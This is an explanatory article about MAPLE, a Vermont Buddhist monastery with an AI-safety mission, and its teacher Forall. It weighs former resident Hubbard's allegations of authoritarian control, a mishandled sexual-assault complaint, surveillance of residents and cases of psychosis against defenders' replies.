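Hubbard writes that MAPLE drew many members from groups including the rationalist community, where fear of AI was common long before ChatGPT, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation. MAPLE seems to have had only a slight institutional link to the rationalists. A commenter in another online discussion said that CFAR's leaders had little to do with MAPLE, and that an employee who did become involved had already left CFAR.

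MAPLE also added the AI residency to its ordinary training and offers an online course, Buddhism for AI. The former AI fellow referred readers to the course for a more accurate version of MAPLE's thinking.

Forall sought out the people building the technology. The Day, a news site for schools, summed up his ambition as winning AI researchers over to Zen Buddhism. In the most prominent article about him in 2023, a profile in The Atlantic, Lowrey reported that he gave talks and held retreats for researchers and developers, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Apple. She also reported that roughly fifty people from the technology industry had attended retreats at MAPLE in the previous few years. He told her he wanted to bring more people to the Buddhist path, to influence technology through the people who make it, and eventually to put the Buddha's enlightenment into the code.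 The New Yorker published a profile in November 2026.

Fifty visitors is a respectable number for a monastery in rural Vermont. Some of them worked at important companies, which partly answers the objection about influence. But people go on retreats for many reasons, and attendance doesn't show whether anyone built something differently afterwards.

Forall's best-connected ally in the industry was probably Chade-Meng Tan, whose foundation is MAPLE's largest known funder. Tan had created a popular mindfulness course for Google's employees, which was roughly what CML had tried to do in schools. Tan and Forall, both Buddhists, wrote a Buddhist book together, and Hubbard writes that the Dalai Lama personally blessed it. The book counts as an AI project only if one accepts MAPLE's theory that spreading Buddhism makes AI safer.

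The documented results therefore consist of teaching and conversation, through a residency, a course, retreats and recorded talks. Neither Goldenberg's summary of the case for MAPLE nor Herschel's more doubtful account mentions a technical paper, a working AI system or a decision at an AI company that MAPLE changed. Herschel wrote that MAPLE had one actual AI researcher and that almost no one else there understood what AI is. MAPLE spends about $600,000 a year, which is too little to train a leading AI model, let alone a superintelligence, so it could affect one only through people who work elsewhere.

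### The collective mind of the machines

Forall's most unusual teaching about AI concerns what he calls the cyborgregore. The word combines "cyborg" with "egregore", an occult term for a mind that arises from a group and acquires aims of its own. The term is also useful without the mysticism, because a company, its customers and its software can together push towards an outcome that no one in particular chose.

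In a public conversation with The Integral Stage, Forall and the host discussed the idea and the possibility of an "Artificial Wisdom" system that could temper and direct AI. He also described a fanatical religion forming around data, whose followers feel compelled to summon a digital superintelligence or deity regardless of the consequences.

Hubbard writes that Forall claimed to have entered samadhi, a state of deep meditative absorption, and to have read the collective mind of all AI systems with the same power that masters use to read people's minds. Forall then told the community that these systems are "definitely suffering". According to Hubbard, he also taught that only MAPLE could cultivate the collective mind needed to make a "cyborg guru", which would lead other cyborgregores towards wisdom and compassion. Hubbard recalls residents saying, in his last days there, that in practice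 this would mean turning Forall's own mind into a kind of AI god.

Hubbard says the teaching dates from after he left in September 2023, so he did not witness it. He calls it a doctrine that MAPLE keeps secret from outsiders. The podcast shows that the basic idea was not secret, though the claim to have made contact may have been. After Goldenberg objected to the supernatural reading, Hubbard changed "deity" to "entity" in his letter and agreed that the concept can be discussed in ordinary terms, but he stood by the report of mind-reading, which is hard to understand that way.

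At least one student seems to have taken the idea literally. In a story on MAPLE's website, a resident describes using meditation to merge with "the algorithm", the collective mind behind what the story calls a global system of destruction. The resident writes that some of that mind got stuck, and that exhaustion and strange physical symptoms followed. Forall heard about this and called the resident in to talk.

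## Authority, departures and public criticism

### Who decides

Forall runs the training as Head Teacher and chairs the nonprofit's board. By Hubbard's account, the board has only two other members, both former students of Forall's: Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, and Maitri Huffaker, who has lived at MAPLE for about five years and is married to its executive director. If the board decides by majority vote, they could overrule Forall, but Huffaker would be voting against the teacher of the place where she lives and her husband works.

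An executive director and a head of Care have shared the leadership with Forall. Hubbard writes that Forall still makes every significant decision, and quotes him telling residents, "This is a dictatorship, and I'm the dictator." When some residents objected to the narrower mission in 2023, Forall answered that people who work at McDonald's don't get to ask whether it should be a restaurant. "You flip the burgers or you quit," he said. One evening the leaders had everyone spend two hours in silence feeling their feelings about the change.

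Forall has no superiors or peers who can step in, unlike most abbots in established Buddhist orders, who may have as much power over their monks. A commenter defending his credentials wrote that he lacks dharma transmission and isn't misleading anyone about it, which is consistent with his biographies, since they don't mention it. Another comment in the same discussion implied that Shinzen Young had given him permission to teach. That made Young the closest Forall had to an outside authority until they fell out in 2022.

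### The open letter of December 2021

The first major public criticism came in an open letter from a former apprentice at Oak, the California branch. Hubbard dates the letter to December 2021. He says she had emailed MAPLE's leaders about the same matter that May, six months after the events, which puts the events in about November 2020.

She accused Oak's executive director of sexual assault. She also wrote that the organisation had shut her out of meetings about the incident and pressed her to sign a statement calling the encounter consensual. Her other charges concerned misleading recruitment, inexperienced leaders, unsafe retreats and the handling of money. In the forum post sharing the letter, *An Open Letter to the Monastic Academy and community members*, she said it also drew on other people's accounts of negligence and abuse over ten years. Hubbard says she knew of twenty to twenty-five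 other reports.

The academy published a written response to the community's concerns, and people from MAPLE answered questions online. One said the leaders had announced a decision about the director, withdrawn it because it was the board's to make, and then waited for the board to remove him. The same person said MAPLE was still looking for a sane way to handle the assault allegation. Meanwhile, a new ethics committee would oversee an internal investigation, mainly by collecting surveys and stories from former trainees.

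The letter's author objected to the choice of overseer because, she wrote, the committee's head had just joined the board, had a large sum invested in MAPLE's village, and was a close relative of one of the four men whose conduct she had questioned. She asked for an outside investigator, but MAPLE does not seem to have appointed one. She also complained that none of the academy's statements addressed Forall's role, which she regarded as directing a cover-up.

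Hubbard supports her on that point and implicates himself in doing so. He flew to California in 2020 to help manage the situation, and writes that he and two others prepared a five-page waiver with guidance from Oak's leaders and, by telephone, from Forall. Hubbard's job was to get her to sign it. He waited two days for her to be in a good mood, then produced it a few minutes before she had to leave for her train, and she signed without reading it. A thief later took the only copy from his car. Hubbard says he had been told that the encounter was consensual and that she was unstable. His confession is first-hand evidence that the organisation tried to protect itself from her, though it doesn't establish what happened between her and the director.

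The former director, then living at the Monastic Academy, replied a few months after the letter in *Gracefully correcting uncalibrated shame*. He described his accuser as a former romantic partner and wrote that when he faces accusations, friends help him tell real mistakes from habitual self-shaming. She responded with a second post explaining why she calls the encounter sexual assault. Hubbard read it in June 2026 and believes her.

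Hubbard says the MAPLE community questioned the former director at length and treated the assault allegation as one man's misconduct. It attributed the rest of the criticism to people who couldn't take Forall's aggressive teaching style. That explanation was a poor answer to the letter, because its author had never trained under Forall.

### How a resident came to defend him

Forall held a retreat in January 2022, soon after the letter. According to Hubbard, he sat in silence through what should have been a guided meditation, left, and later told the retreatants, "I'm abandoning you." He threatened to leave for good if they could not receive his true teachings.

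Within hours of the retreat's end, Hubbard emailed the board to defend Forall. In the email, titled *What is MAPLE to me?*, he called MAPLE a refuge and praised Forall's grace and intelligence. He acknowledged that people had called Forall aggressive, arrogant and even totalitarian, but thought it would be a great loss if others could not train this way. He now says he deeply regrets sending the email.

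The email shows why praise from current residents should be read with some caution. A person who has just spent a week or two meditating on little sleep, and has heard his teacher threaten to leave, is in a bad position to judge that teacher. But Hubbard still stands by some of the email. In 2022 he described his spiritual openings at MAPLE as the most beautiful experiences of his life, and in 2026, with nothing to gain, he still credits Forall with profound experiences.

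### The 2022 report and the break with Young

That same January, Forall asked a resident trained as a therapist to interview former trainees. This was probably the investigation the academy had publicly promised. The resident spoke to eleven people and wrote up the results before the interviews were finished.

As Hubbard summarises it, the report described powerful retreats, deep practice and close friendships. It also described severe distress caused by Forall's talks on the collapse of society, his extreme volatility, and pressure that led to panic attacks and hospital visits. Some interviewees said leaders had dismissed their complaints as psychological projection. The report proposed mild changes: honest channels for feedback, exit interviews and an accountability board. Hubbard writes that Forall never replied to its author, and months later told the community in passing that the report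 "lacked clarity".

Eleven interviews can't show how common any of this was, and people with strong feelings may have been the most likely to agree to be interviewed. But Forall had commissioned the work himself and chosen who would do it, so it is hard to dismiss as an outside attack.

Around the same time, while donors and fellow teachers were asking questions, Young set Forall three conditions. Hubbard remembers two of them, which were to talk less about catastrophe and to stop giving trainees intellectually demanding professional jobs as part of their unpaid training.

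Two people who were at the community meeting after that call remember it differently. Hubbard recalls Forall pacing back and forth, deriding Young and questioning his integrity. He says the executive director and the head of Care were alarmed enough to meet Forall the next morning and press him to get professional help, but he did not agree to. A defender of MAPLE recalls Forall saying how good it was that someone had finally made concrete recommendations. The defender says that Forall read all three aloud word for word and asked residents to consider them, and that MAPLE adopted some changes. Hubbard replies that the invitation was largely rhetorical because Forall's tone made clear what he thought of the conditions.

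Hubbard and the defender also differ over who ended the relationship. Hubbard writes that MAPLE and Young severed all formal ties. The defender says MAPLE invited Young to lead its next lay ordination and that Young declined. Both can be true, since a teacher whose conditions had not been met might well decline. Young does not seem to have given his own account publicly. The defender mentioned a recording of the meeting, which would settle the question of tone if MAPLE released it.

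### The 2023 report and the departures

In 2023 former members sent the board a much longer report. Hubbard describes it as about fifty pages, with testimony from more than a dozen people, including former leaders and two of MAPLE's cofounders. Two board members resigned, and two of Forall's more loyal former students replaced them. The members who resigned do not seem to have publicly explained why, so the link between the report and their resignations depends on Hubbard's account. He says no one told residents that the report existed, though Forall often attacked its author in front of them and called the author "malevolent".

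The change of board matters more than the report's reception, because residents had little say and only the board had the legal power to restrain Forall. If Hubbard is right, the board had closer ties to Forall after responding to the most detailed complaint it ever received than it had before.

Hubbard left that September in a group that included the executive director. He usually counts seven people, including himself, although one sentence in his letter implies eight. The group made up roughly a quarter to a third of the monastery's twenty to thirty people. Hubbard recalls Forall telling those who stayed that the group served the god of Humanism and lacked integrity. Forall calls humanism one of the false religions of the modern world.

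In two stories on MAPLE's website, a resident mentions to Forall that many people have left, Forall answers that only one or two did, and the resident realises he is right. The second story limits the count to people who left "due to these events", so Forall may have been excluding those he thought left for other reasons. Hubbard says a resident he spoke to a year later had forgotten that seven people left together and asked him to list their names.

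Residents write these stories, called MAPLE Tales, sometimes in compulsory sessions, and Forall edits them before publication. By the time of Hubbard's letter there were 167. They are useful evidence because MAPLE chose to publish them. In one, Forall tells a resident that a departing friend has "taken your love, and betrayed you" and that the friend wants the community to fall apart. Hubbard says this friend had offered to stay for several weeks to hand over their duties, and that MAPLE's leaders gave them 24 hours to leave.

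MAPLE has shrunk since then. Hubbard puts the number living there full time at about ten, down from a peak of about 35.

### Microphones and chore times

In the spring of 2023, Forall announced that residents would be surveilled more, for their own benefit. MAPLE's quarterly report for autumn 2025 describes a "benevolent surveillance system" that uses data to strengthen people's practice. According to Hubbard, MAPLE now times each resident's chores and posts the results where everyone can see them.

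Hubbard worries more about a microphone in the room where residents have private interviews with Forall. MAPLE says it is there for convenience. Residents used to bring their own recorders, and now they get the recording by email. This saves them some trouble, but it also gives MAPLE a copy. Residents sometimes confess things in these interviews that they would tell no one else. Hubbard gives no example of anyone misusing a recording, and he only presumes that Forall and possibly other leaders can listen to the recordings. But even if nobody ever misuses one, a resident thinking of leaving has reason to wonder whether someone might.

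### Hubbard's letter

Hubbard published his letter on LessWrong, a rationalist forum, in the second half of 2026. He had sat twenty-six retreats in his three and a half years at MAPLE, and had since talked at length with dozens of former residents and apprentices. About half of his quotations come from recordings or written material, and the rest from memory. He worked on the letter full-time for months while friends paid his living costs. Two of those friends, Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, help run LessWrong. Hubbard says he had reached his conclusions long before he received this support.

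Hubbard also writes in the letter that many people at MAPLE became calmer, healthier, more focused and easier to be around, often while the training was harming them. He calls going there the best decision he ever made and leaving the second best.

Hubbard arranges his charges under the four kinds of control that define a high-control group in a model by Steven Hassan, a therapist who once belonged to the Unification Church. Under behaviour, he lists sleep of about six hours a night, and about five on retreat. He also writes that Forall pushed one resident to break up with a partner outside the community and urged couples inside it to have children. Under information, he lists Forall's rule that any other teacher a resident studied had to be both Asian and ordained. He says residents who saw a therapist risked seeming untrustworthy. This mattered because Forall scored residents on trustworthiness,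 based partly on whether they trusted him, and the scores affected who got leadership posts and solitary retreats.

Hubbard alleges that Forall swung between warmth and rage, and that the community worked to win the warmth back. In his account, when a resident once nodded off during a talk, Forall ordered everyone to keep their eyes on his face for the remaining ninety minutes. Each time someone looked away, the whole room had to stand up and sit down again, which happened about twenty times. Hubbard also says that during a 2022 retreat, Forall mocked people with COVID for needing rest.

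He also accuses Forall of being willing to accept, for the sake of the mission, trauma that left students unable to work for the rest of their lives. He says Forall once asked a roomful of residents what proportion of traumatised students would be acceptable. Herschel, the former resident, wasn't there but made a similar point in 2025 and still broadly stands by it. The question is fair to ask people before they join, as an army or a mountaineering expedition might, but less fair to ask exhausted students already in training, especially when nobody is counting the injured.

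### The replies

Goldenberg calls the harsh criticisms of MAPLE "spurious or confused". Goldenberg plans to leave in a few months, needs nothing further from MAPLE, and expects that defending it could damage future job prospects. Self-interest is therefore an unlikely motive, though loyalty after five years is possible. Goldenberg also asks readers not to skip to the replies to Hubbard, because those replies rest on the argument that the world needs a new kind of monastery. Anyone who doubts that MAPLE can reduce the danger from AI will therefore find the defence of its methods much weaker.

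In the discussion under Hubbard's letter, Goldenberg got Hubbard to soften his wording about the cyborgregore and to agree that a sentence on ordination was ambiguous. Neither concession affects Hubbard's main charges. MAPLE also issued an official response. Hubbard says that before the New Yorker profile came out, MAPLE sent a newsletter calling the reporter an evangelist for the mainstream cult.

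Herschel's response is more useful for judging the facts, because Herschel is sympathetic to MAPLE and knows it as an insider. Herschel wrote that Hubbard's factual claims seemed broadly true, but disliked some of their tone and implications. Herschel's main objection was to Hassan's model, which would condemn MAPLE's methods even if they were the right ones. A commenter made the same point using the example of army recruits, who hand over control of their lives because they want the army to change them. On this view, the question for a newcomer is whether to be changed by this person in this place.

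Others replied that almost any group's conduct looks reasonable from within its own beliefs, even that of Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997 expecting to board a spaceship. A better test is to judge MAPLE by its own aim. One commenter argued that such conditions were very unlikely to produce good AI safety research, or good intellectual work of almost any kind. Tired people who are afraid to disagree with their leader make poor researchers. Young's second condition concerned much the same problem.

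Some students remain devoted to Forall. One who arrived at Willow in 2020 and began training in Vermont that autumn still calls him "my root teacher" six years later. Another commenter knew a resident from some years ago who had criticized Forall bluntly and said that Forall had taken the criticism into account. Both accounts are compatible with Hubbard's, since he never claims that everyone was harmed and thinks MAPLE has become more controlling over time.

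### What strict monasteries also do

Several commenters wished Hubbard had separated what is normal in a monastery from what is not. He does so to some extent, accepting that the stricter monasteries of Japan, and some in the United States, also restrict sleep, prescribe dress and require work. In *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, Herschel treats psychological damage as normal in monastic life, especially in Rinzai Zen. One participant in the later discussion added that traditionally trained teachers cheerfully say their own revered masters screamed at students and demeaned them.

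This weakens Hubbard's case only on harshness. It is a weaker defence of the practices he says he has not met at the four other monasteries he has visited. These include, by his account, the public mockery, the compulsory appeals to residents' families for money, the open hostility to other Western teachers, and the recording of private interviews. Long solitary retreats are a less clear case. Some Zen monasteries offer them, but Hubbard says that people on long retreats usually practise in a group, with several teachers. He later sat a ninety-day retreat under another teacher and did not come out destabilised as he had at MAPLE. When a retreatant speaks only to Forall for two months, nobody else is in a position to notice that the retreat is going badly.

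Consent is harder to judge, because Herschel thinks MAPLE is careful to get informed consent from people who join but makes dissenting ideas very difficult to hold once they are there. Someone who agrees to little sleep and hard criticism has not necessarily agreed to lose the ability to reconsider. After the open letter, one commenter who had defended MAPLE as an intense but legitimate monastery came to doubt that Forall was skilled enough for what he was attempting.

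### The psychosis estimate

Hubbard knows of five residents who he believes had some form of psychosis during or after their training. Two of these cases led to involuntary hospital treatment. He calculates that the five made up 14 per cent of the roughly 35 residents during his time there, and compares this with a lifetime rate of about 3 per cent among American adults. Separately, he counts five residents who had suicidal thoughts.

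The figure of 35 is probably too low. Hubbard also gives it as the peak number living at MAPLE at one time, and more people than that must have passed through in three and a half years. The five cases also span about five years, and at the same rate of arrival, 35 residents in three and a half years would become 50 in five. Counting apprentices and long-term guests would raise the total further.

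| People counted | Rate with all five cases | Rate with the two hospital cases |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 14% | 6% |
| 50 | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 5% | 2% |
| 300 | 1.7% | 0.7% |

The last two rows assume that no apprentice or guest became psychotic, but Hubbard did not set out to count cases among them. His own figure of five cases among 35 people is also uncertain, since it is statistically compatible with an underlying rate of about 5 to 30 per cent.

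The comparison with 3 per cent, however, understates the difference, because 3 per cent is the risk over a whole lifetime and Hubbard's cases fall within about five years. If half of the lifetime risk comes in a person's twenties and thirties, about 0.4 per cent of people that age would have a first episode in any five-year period, or fewer than one among 100 people. Even the two hospital cases would then be about five times the expected number. The 14 per cent figure is therefore unreliable, but correcting it does not remove the concern.

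Hubbard is not a clinician, though, and he admits that others would dispute some of his cases. His description of psychosis includes excessive paranoia and grandiose beliefs, which a psychiatrist might diagnose as something else or not diagnose at all. The people at MAPLE may also have been at higher risk before they came. Herschel writes that most arrive already traumatised and leave about as badly off, or perhaps a little better. The fairest comparison, with similar people at other centres that run long, intensive retreats, would help separate the effects of Forall's methods from those of meditating twelve hours a day.

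Hubbard is also sure that he missed cases, because residents hid them from him or he failed to recognise them. Only a survey of everyone who trained in a given period, including those who left happy and those who never spoke to him, could give the actual rate of such cases. MAPLE is the only organisation likely to have all their names. The exit interviews proposed in the 2022 report would have provided some of this information.
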